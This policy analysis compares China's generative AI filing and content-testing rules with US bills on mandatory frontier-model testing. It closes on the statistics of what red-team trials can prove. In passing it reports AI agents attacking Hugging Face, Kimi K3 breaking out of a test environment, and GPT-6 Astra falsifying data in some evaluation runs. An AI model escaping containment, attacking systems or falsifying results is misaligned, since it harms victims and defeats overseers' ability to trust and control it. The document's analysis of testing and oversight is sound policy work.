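The duty comes from the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023. A draft published that April would have required every provider to apply for a security assessment before serving the public, according to the Library of Congress (2023). Article 17 of the final version limits the duty to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, reported from interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024 that this phrase still generally covers all public-facing chatbots and image generators.

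What a company has to do depends on what it offers and to whom, as Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, a legal analysis from August 2026, explains:

- A company that trains its own model and offers it to the mainland public must file the service with the CAC.
- A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers for the public must also file, if the model has not already been through the process.
- A company whose app simply calls a filed model over the internet needs only a lighter registration with the local branch of the regulator.
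- A company that uses AI only among its own staff needs neither.

Heavily retraining a filed model can make it a new model that needs its own filing, but no published rule sets the threshold.

Article 2 exempts research, development and any use that does not reach the mainland public. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train a model of any capability level and run it internally without filing. The research prototype behind the Hugging Face attack would probably have been exempt.

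Regulators can warn a company that breaks the rules, order corrections and suspend the service. They can also have foreign services blocked. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against misuse of AI apps and made failure to file one of its first targets. The first phase dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, though that figure includes products with other violations.

### The developer's own tests

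The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, explains how to assess a service, which the Measures do not. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it. An earlier version was not legally binding, but ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard* expected it might become binding in practice, and called compliance a necessary condition for approval.

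The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert the state, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate answers and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

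The developer, or an agency it hires, writes banks of test questions, draws a random sample from each and scores the model's answers.

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

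The main bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and 20 on each of the other 14. That makes 1,130 questions, of which 850 are about core values or discrimination. The developer can choose the subjects of the other 870 questions needed to reach 2,000.

The third test stops a developer from passing the others with a model that refuses anything sensitive. Its questions must cover subjects including China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", so the model has to discuss them within the rules.

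The standard also bars developers from using a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering, people must check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% of them must be acceptable.

A 90% pass rate is better suited to moderating content than to preventing disasters. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. That might be tolerable if the bad answers are rude or defamatory, but not if they are working instructions for a nerve agent. The tests also measure only what a model says when asked, so a model with expert hacking skills could pass if its answers were acceptable. CAISI and AISI instead try to find out the most a model can do with tools and many attempts.

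The developer's results are weak evidence even about content, because the developer writes the questions. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, so a high score may partly reflect preparation for the test. The standard is stricter than a rule requiring only one test before release, because developers must refresh the question banks every month and repeat the assessment after each important change to the model.

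### The regulator's tests

The CAC does not rely on the developer's results alone. The process Bit Wise describes has several steps, though the lawyers warned that it was informal and kept changing:

1. The company completes an ordinary algorithm registration, which is largely a formality.
2. For a public generative AI service, it then submits a fuller file with its safety assessment, user agreement, data-labelling rules, list of blocked keywords and test questions.
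3. It gives the provincial office of the regulator test accounts, so officials can use the model before the public does. Some lawyers said the CAC had outsourced this testing to other agencies.
4. If officials dislike the answers, the company retrains the model and tries again, sometimes more than once.
5. Once officials accept the filing, they publish it. The company must display the model's name and filing number in its product, according to TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*.

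Officials do not publish the questions they ask, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content control was the top priority. One lawyer said a company can hardly fail, because it can keep adjusting its model. Some companies may keep doing so for a long time without the public knowing, because the government publishes only successful filings.

Scholars disagree about whether to call this a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who say that many firms now merely register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, argues that officials have treated registration like licensing by withholding acceptance until they are satisfied. The written rules support Zhang's view, since Article 17 borrows its filing procedure from a 2022 regulation that gave companies ten working days after launch to file. But the practice the lawyers describe supports Sheehan's,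 because a public service that has to wait for officials' acceptance faces preclearance.

After launch, Article 14 of the Measures requires providers to stop illegal content, correct the model and report to the authorities. They must also report customers who use the service for illegal activities. Unlike the American arrangements, this is a general national duty to report, but it covers content and customers. The Measures would probably not require a report if an agent broke into another company's servers during an internal test, though other Chinese laws might.

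### Time taken and services approved

In February 2026, Beijing officials said they had cut the city's average filing time to two months by giving companies individual guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Landscape* estimated that, nationally, reviews of newly developed models usually take two to five months. Even the Beijing average is twice the maximum access period in Executive Order 14409.

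The number of approvals has grown quickly. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed national filing, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Ten months later the total was 1,245, with another 955 applications registered locally, according to regulator figures reported in ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). One company can file several services, so these figures are not counts of models or companies. Calculating a pass rate would also require a published count of submissions.

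### Cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks

The 31 risks do not include help with a cyber attack, help with a biological weapon, or loss of human control. The headings on terrorism and national security could include questions about weapons, but developers do not have to write any. The standard directs developers to audit their code and look for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour). These checks protect the model from attackers but do not measure its ability to attack others.

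Chinese guidance covers the larger dangers more fully. TC260, the committee that prepared the standard, has published a safety framework each September since 2024. The first edition said a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report published by Prothom Alo. The second revised its coverage of several risks, including the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted it was not a binding regulatory document. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns of automated cyber attacks and of models that improve themselves faster than people can foresee or control.

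The new framework also covers political dangers. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* reports that the framework lists threats to the state's ideological security and treats foreign export controls that disrupt supply chains as a safety risk. Such frameworks can shape national standards, which in turn shape industry rules, so the third edition may affect filings later.

Binding rules have changed less. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new legal requirement, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. In May 2026 three government bodies issued a policy that lists "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and tells developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. A mandatory national standard for agent safety is still in preparation, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. If the standard includes tests that an agent must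 pass before launch, China's rules would be much closer to what American advocates of mandatory testing want.

Some testing for these dangers already happens outside the filing process. AI Safety in China reported that a state-backed testing institution has extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks. Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, runs a private platform that tracks cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 developers. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* describes the platform as the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that another state-led benchmark, begun in July 2026, targets more ordinary problems such as data leaks and false answers.

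China's filing regime did not prevent the release of GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, though both would help with cyber attacks. Kimi K3 also broke out of one of AISI's test environments, but it did not try to breach other companies' websites.

### Downloadable weights and exports

The Measures regulate services and do not mention downloadable weights. Anyone who uses published weights to offer a service to the Chinese public has to file, but anyone who runs them privately or abroad does not. The rules can therefore control a Chinese chatbot's output to Chinese users while the same model circulates freely elsewhere. The American review framework also leaves out open-weight models.

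Chinese companies have good commercial reasons to publish weights. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* notes that publishing them draws attention from investors and skilled staff, and that a shortage of advanced chips makes it hard for the companies to serve many users directly. The government may still tighten the rules. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* predicts that it may treat open models differently according to their risk.

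A more concrete proposal came on 16 October 2026, when the commerce and science ministries published draft export controls. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a company would need a licence to export the weights or other core technology of a model that meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in California
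- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a recognised measure, such as performance or use.

ChinaTalk estimated that no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold. The largest training runs had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of that threshold. Four models had passed the second threshold. Weights that are already public are exempt, which gives companies a reason to publish before the rule becomes final. While the draft is pending, exporters must register before they transfer the listed technologies. The registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, so the ministry may intend registration to cover publishing weights.

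The draft would also ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, by Ding and Anderson, reports that companies have begun to respond. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their latest models, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship. Z.ai acted before the draft appeared. In August, it warned organisations about vulnerabilities before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3.

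These export controls would come closer than the filing regime to regulating what a model can do, but a model that needed an export licence could still launch in China after an ordinary content review.

### What the Chinese case proves about mandatory testing

Mandatory review before public release has not halted Chinese AI. China's developers have needed the state's acceptance for public services since 2023, yet GLM-5.2 matched American models only four to six months older, and *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) described widespread global adoption of Chinese open-weight models. This weakens the argument, often made by opponents of preclearance in the United States, that it would halt innovation and give China the lead.

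China's review process may have slowed its AI development. A two-month review would equal between a third and a half of GLM-5.2's lag behind the American models. But the shortage of chips is an obvious alternative explanation for the lag, and a company waiting for approval can launch abroad or concentrate on business customers in the meantime. That flexibility also makes China's experience a limited guide for the United States. China's rules may be tolerable because they don't restrict research, internal use or foreign releases. An American law that delayed every release of a frontier model would hold developers back more.

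The other reading is that China's tests are too different from dangerous-capability tests to count as a precedent. Writing a few thousand questions and marking the answers takes little work compared with testing for dangerous capabilities, for which AISI spent five months building a single simulated network. China's experience is therefore little evidence of what mandatory cyber or biological tests would cost, or whether they would catch a dangerous model.

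Civil-liberties critics can also point out that Chinese officials use unpublished tests, do not disclose rejections and can hold back a service until they approve of its answers. The same discretion in Washington could let an administration punish a chatbot for its political answers. But censorship was an intended purpose of the Chinese reviews from the start, since Article 4 of the Measures puts socialist values first among the duties of providers. An American statute could make political use harder by limiting officials to listed dangers and requiring them to publish the criteria and give reasons for a refusal.

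A US law confined to frontier models would require far fewer reviews than China's system, since the Commerce Department found in 2024 that no more than 15 companies passed the Biden order's thresholds. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up with filings and was considering full reviews for only the riskiest models. The US law would have a similarly narrow scope from the start.

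## Bills in Congress that would require testing

Three bills and two drafts in Congress would require developers to accept testing or outside review of frontier models, or would let officials stop a release. They differ on whether a company must wait before releasing a model and on how much evidence officials need to extend the wait. None had become law by early December 2026.

### A testing programme in the Energy Department

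In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would give the Energy Department, which runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, 90 days to set up a testing programme for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations.

The tests would be classified. Red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers would try to jailbreak each system, and outside assessors would run blind evaluations where feasible. The testers would estimate how likely a system is to escape control, threaten critical infrastructure, help an adversary build weapons, or deceive the people who run it. The bill also lists "significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", which would be hard to measure by testing a single model.

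Every developer of such a system, whatever its revenue, would have to take part and hand over its code, training data and weights on request. The duty would begin when a company takes steps to start a training run, and it would also apply to a company that substantially modifies someone else's model. Nobody could release a covered system, including as open weights, without complying. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

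However, the bill sets no pass mark or waiting period. A developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had done very badly in the tests, or release it before the tests were finished. Officials would still have some indirect control over timing, because a developer that has not supplied requested material is breaking the law. A large enough request could therefore hold up a release for weeks, and the bill sets no limit on such delays.

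The programme's stated purpose is to gather evidence for Congress. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including any licensing requirements. The programme would also have to develop options for managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

In September 2026 the two senators wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote. They cited that summer's attacks by AI agents and argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

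### Review by the National Security Agency

The American AI Security Act comes closest to preclearance. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it in the House on 10 November 2026. The Commerce Department would write the regulations, and the NSA would review each covered model before its first release and again after any substantial modification.

According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA the model and information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The agency would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber attacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to review the model and could extend the review only once, by another 30 days, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

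The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release. Officials therefore could not block a model simply by not answering, as China's regulator can. But an overstretched NSA could let a dangerous model through by missing the deadline. To avoid this, it might issue broad recommendations on the last day, which the developer would have to carry out.

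How often a developer would need a review would depend on what counts as a substantial modification. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks later, in mid-November. If the later model counted as a substantial modification, OpenAI would have needed a second review between the two launches, and a 60-day review would have taken up most of that time.

### The FRONTIER Act

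The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) relies mainly on private reviewers. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. The draft also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research. It would have written CAISI into law with $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

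The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Its authors split the draft up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). They introduced the rules for frontier models as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) places heavier duties on larger companies:

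- Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on the model by the time it is released, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A "large" developer must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, hire an auditor every year to check that it does, and send the government regular summaries of the risks from internal use. A developer is large if, over the previous three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
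- A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, must also hire a licensed verifier.

Much of this resembles the laws of California, New York and Illinois, but the bill goes further in places. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, whereas California leaves those requirements to the companies. The bill's definition of a critical safety incident is also wider and includes loss of control of a model even when nobody is hurt, so a developer would probably have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The developer would report to the government, but the bill does not require it to tell the victim.

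A developer would need an auditor or a verifier only if it met both the revenue test and the spending test, so a well-funded laboratory with no revenue could train the most capable model in the world without either. The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so could not extend the law to a dangerous model trained with less computing power.

#### Licensed verifiers

The verifiers, called independent verification organisations, would judge whether a company's precautions are good enough. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the likelihood and size of each. The verifiers would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report to the company and the under secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to say how it will fix any problems, and the verifier would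 have another seven to say whether the proposed fixes are enough.

The company would choose and pay its verifier, which would give the verifier a reason to be lenient. However, the under secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because victims could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

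These provisions would not require a company to wait for a test before releasing a model. A model could go on sale shortly after one six-monthly report and be in use for months before the next. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the under secretary could order an extra assessment at any time.

#### Emergency orders

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". Catastrophic risk means much the same as it does in the state laws, with identical thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

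The bill defines "imminent" loosely, as "present or impending". Under a literal reading, officials would have to show that the risk exists now, rather than that a disaster is about to happen. A court might still give the word its ordinary meaning, which would make orders much harder to justify.

The secretary could begin with a provisional order of up to 45 days, based on a preliminary determination. The company would normally get a chance to fix the problem first. It could ask for a hearing within ten days of receiving the order, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with new findings. Except for constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. Violating an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day,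 and a wilful violation could bring ten years in prison.

The bill makes these emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The clause looks like a response to episodes such as the export-control letter that took Anthropic's models offline in June. It might not have prevented that episode, because officials could have said the letter was about foreign access rather than catastrophe. An emergency order would have required them to describe the danger in writing and send the order to Congress within three days.

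After the Hugging Face attack, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's original sponsors, sought to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). By November, Trahan was rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

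### The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft

Three senators have been negotiating another bill: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They have not published a text. The main account of the bill's terms is a September Reuters report, summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

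The draft would create a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models.

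But Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who was reviewing the bill that month, complained in Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'* that much of it dealt with reporting incidents after they happened. Both accounts could be accurate if the blocking power was only a small part of the draft, or if the terms were still changing.

Anthropic has also shared a draft bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it follows a framework the company published in June, which covers developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. A developer of such models with no revenue would therefore be covered if it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

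Developers would test their own models, publish safety plans and report major incidents. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each company and its models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. To stop a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C. that there is a foreseeable, near-term risk of a catastrophe that would kill or badly hurt more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or the model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

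Anthropic has a stake in that last rule because the government had switched off its products by letter. That does not make the rule bad, but the draft would put a heavier burden on officials than any of the other four proposals is known to.

### The five proposals compared

| | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | American AI Security Act | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
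| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Developers of "covered foundation models" | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties for larger companies | Developers of the most advanced models | Developers of very large models with high AI revenue or research spending |
| Who tests | Energy Department | NSA | Developers, with licensed verifiers for the largest | Disputed | Developers and registered outside evaluators |
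| When | No set time | Before release, for 30 days plus a possible 30 | Developer's report by release; verifier's at least every six months | Not settled | Regular reviews |
| What can stop a release | Failure to take part or hand over material | Failure to follow NSA recommendations | Imminent catastrophic risk | A judgement that the model is unsafe | Near-term risk of mass casualties or damage above $1 billion |
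| Who decides | Not specified | NSA | Commerce secretary | The government, subject to challenge in court | A federal judge |
| Penalty | At least $1 million a day | Not reported | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order | Not reported | Not reported |
| Effect on state law | No preemption clause | Not reported | Displaces state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Overrides state AI laws | Overrides some state AI laws |

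### One model under all five

Suppose each proposal became law unchanged and was fully in force by 2028. A very large American company finishes a closed model, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, on 1 March. Its tests show that the model can take over a well-defended simulated network by itself. That same day, the company gives the authorities everything the law requires. It wants to release the model as soon as possible.

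| Proposal | Earliest release | What officials would need to block it |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 1 March | Proof that the company had not taken part or had withheld material |
| American AI Security Act | 31 March, or 30 April with an extension | A recommendation that the company had not carried out |
| FRONTIER Act | 1 March | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk, then written findings |
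| Senate draft | 1 March, on the terms reported | A judgement that the model is unsafe, by a standard not yet agreed |
| Anthropic's draft | 1 March | Evidence that persuades a judge of a near-term catastrophe |

The NSA dates are based on the agency using all the time it has. Under the other four proposals, the company could release the model the day it was finished unless officials were ready to act.

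The test result would affect decisions differently under each proposal. The NSA could respond to it directly, for example by recommending stronger safeguards, and press accounts mention no minimum level of danger for a recommendation. Under the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, officials would have to connect the result to a disaster as large as the law specifies. The company would argue that a simulation with no human defenders does not show that the model could cause $1 billion in damage, especially with its safeguards on. The government would reply that many hospitals and utilities have weaker defences than the simulated network.

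The outcome could depend on who has to be convinced. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary makes the decision, and a court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge decides whether to halt the model in the first place. Evidence that reasonable people could interpret either way would probably be enough for an emergency order but might not persuade a judge.

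An emergency order served on 1 March could last until 15 April. If the secretary issued a final order just before then, it could keep the model off the market until mid-July. Extending it further would require new findings.

If the company keeps the model for its own use, as OpenAI did with the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, the NSA review would never begin, because only a planned release triggers it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would still require the company to take part in the programme, and the FRONTIER Act's verifiers and emergency orders would still apply.

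### The bill that one senator stopped

On 29 September 2026, before the Senate left for the elections, Warner asked for unanimous consent to pass a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Unanimous consent skips the usual debate and vote but fails if any senator objects. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

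Cruz was negotiating a rival bill, which may explain the objection. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported the same day that those negotiations were at a standstill. Cruz said he was frustrated by the lack of bipartisan agreement and that the committee could not take up the bill until after the elections.

One objection was enough to block Warner's bill, so the defeat is weak evidence of how many senators support it. Warner wanted Congress to agree on safety protocols by the end of the year and thought a law based on incident reports would act too late. "We can't wait to have an incident and then look back," he told Reuters. He said he would keep pushing the bill.

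### Prospects after the November elections

Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December. Any of these bills not passed before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Democrats will then have majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, according to Lau and colleagues. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a testing bill with every Democrat's support would still need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require 11 Republican senators and about 31 more House members if everyone voted.

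Trump's position therefore matters a great deal. In September he called the idea of AI destroying the world a "hoax" and suggested that strongly enforced regulation would bankrupt the industry, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Two weeks later he signed the accord with AI companies that left open the possibility of making its measures law. A bill requiring the outside audits that the companies have already accepted would be harder for him to reject than one requiring an NSA review.

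Public concern about AI may help the bills' supporters. Crowell & Moring cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write legislation. Nat Purser, whose organisation supports mandatory audits, told AP there was "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress".

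But supporters have not agreed on what to pass. Besides the five proposals, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, want developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and want the homeland security secretary to be able to order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Warner has separately proposed a NIST-led process to test and verify models.

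Committee rivalries could also slow the bills. Some Democrats want a special committee on AI, but incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own authority.

### The dispute over preemption

Preemption of state AI laws may be harder to settle than testing. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against an attempt to block state AI laws, and a later attempt to put preemption in the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

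The June draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the draft, argued that a patchwork of 50 state laws would make it harder for American companies to compete with China.

Some groups that want strict federal rules also opposed the draft. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said it would turn the current floor on state AI laws into "a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought a national standard should protect people at least as much as the laws it displaces.

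The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower but has no end date. It would bar states from placing new obligations on developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the preemption's targets. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. Their attorneys general could also help enforce the federal law.

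The bill does fairly well by Steinhauser's test when compared with existing state laws. It defines incidents more broadly than California currently does and gives verifiers more to judge. But it would stop states from going further. California probably could not adopt its expert panel's proposals for 48-hour incident reports and state-assigned auditors. It might still be able to adopt the panel's proposed power to order an emergency shutdown, because that power is not a disclosure rule, an audit or an incident report.

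The bill could also free companies from state duties before the federal ones begin, unless Congress changes the timing. The preemption clause has no start date of its own, so it would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law. Developers would then have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks, and the government would have up to 180 days to set up a way to receive incident reports.

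Trahan's rewritten bill would preempt only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. This would meet Carson's objection, but it would give companies much less of what they want from a federal law. Developers would still have to follow the strictest state's law, and California could keep raising its requirements. Democrats can pass that version in the House without Republican votes, but in the Senate they would need at least four Republicans, and the bill's Republican co-author has not yet accepted it.

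## What a government test can show before release

Most of the bills in Congress rely on tests or outside reviews of frontier models, so their effect would depend on how much a test can establish. One success proves that a model can do something dangerous. For example, when GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest simulated network, it proved that it could break into that network under the conditions of the test. Failures prove much less, and no number of them can prove that a model lacks an ability. A model that has failed 300 times might succeed on the next attempt, or with better tools.

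One jailbreak during testing proves that a model's safeguards have a gap, and one unauthorised attack proves that the model will sometimes attack. If testers find no such failures, they can only estimate an upper limit on how often the failures happen.

### How much a clean record proves

If a model fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent, the probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of about 3/*n*, which is 1% after 300 trials. If the true failure rate were higher than 1%, a tester would see 300 trials without a failure less than 5% of the time. But a rate of 1% is still compatible with that result, and it would mean about 10,000 failures in a million uses.

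The same formula gives the chance of catching a fault of a known frequency. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 trials on average has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.999^300) of appearing at least once in 300 trials and about a 95% chance in 3,000.

| True failure rate | Failures in a million uses | Chance of seeing one in 300 trials | In 3,000 trials | In 30,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
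| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

Real models do fail at these low rates. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave it a simulated research task 10,000 times. Astra falsified data in 17 of those runs, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). At that rate, a tester who ran the task only 100 times would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsified data. The older GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs, so a test of that size was plenty to reveal the problem.

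Clean results are much better evidence about common faults than about rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the difference for a test of 520 prompts, the size of a widely used set of harmful requests. If officials initially think a model is equally likely to fail once in 100 prompts or once in 200, 520 clean answers lower the chance that it has the higher failure rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are instead one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the same result lowers that chance only to about 44%.

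The number of trials officials need also depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. Starting from even odds, that regulator would need 915 clean trials to rule out a rate of one in 100 in favour of one in 200. Ruling out one in 10,000 in favour of one in 20,000 would take 92,097.

Testers can sometimes use a small set of questions to forecast risks in a much larger one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each question was to produce a harmful answer, even if the model usually refused. They then extrapolated from the ten riskiest questions to estimate the risk of the worst question in a larger set. When they used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000, their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true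 value 86% of the time. The forecasts are useful for finding problems early, but a tenfold error could change a release decision. The method also assumes that users ask the same kinds of questions as testers, and the misuse forecasts did not cover attackers who adapt to the model's answers.

### Why real trials are not independent

Testers often write many questions from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur applies a standard correction, dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of questions per template and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same template. For 300 questions, with ten per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The questions then count as roughly 158 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 1.9%.

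Testers learn less from repeating a prompt than from trying a new one. Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, covered 328 prompts with five responses to each, and counted four prompts as failures. One of those four disrupted the model in about half of its sampled responses. The 1,640 responses were not 1,640 independent trials, because responses to the same prompt tend to fail together.

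A 1% failure rate could mean that every prompt works 1% of the time, or that one prompt in 100 always works. The difference matters for security because attackers do not choose prompts at random. An attacker who finds a prompt that always works can keep using it and share it with others.

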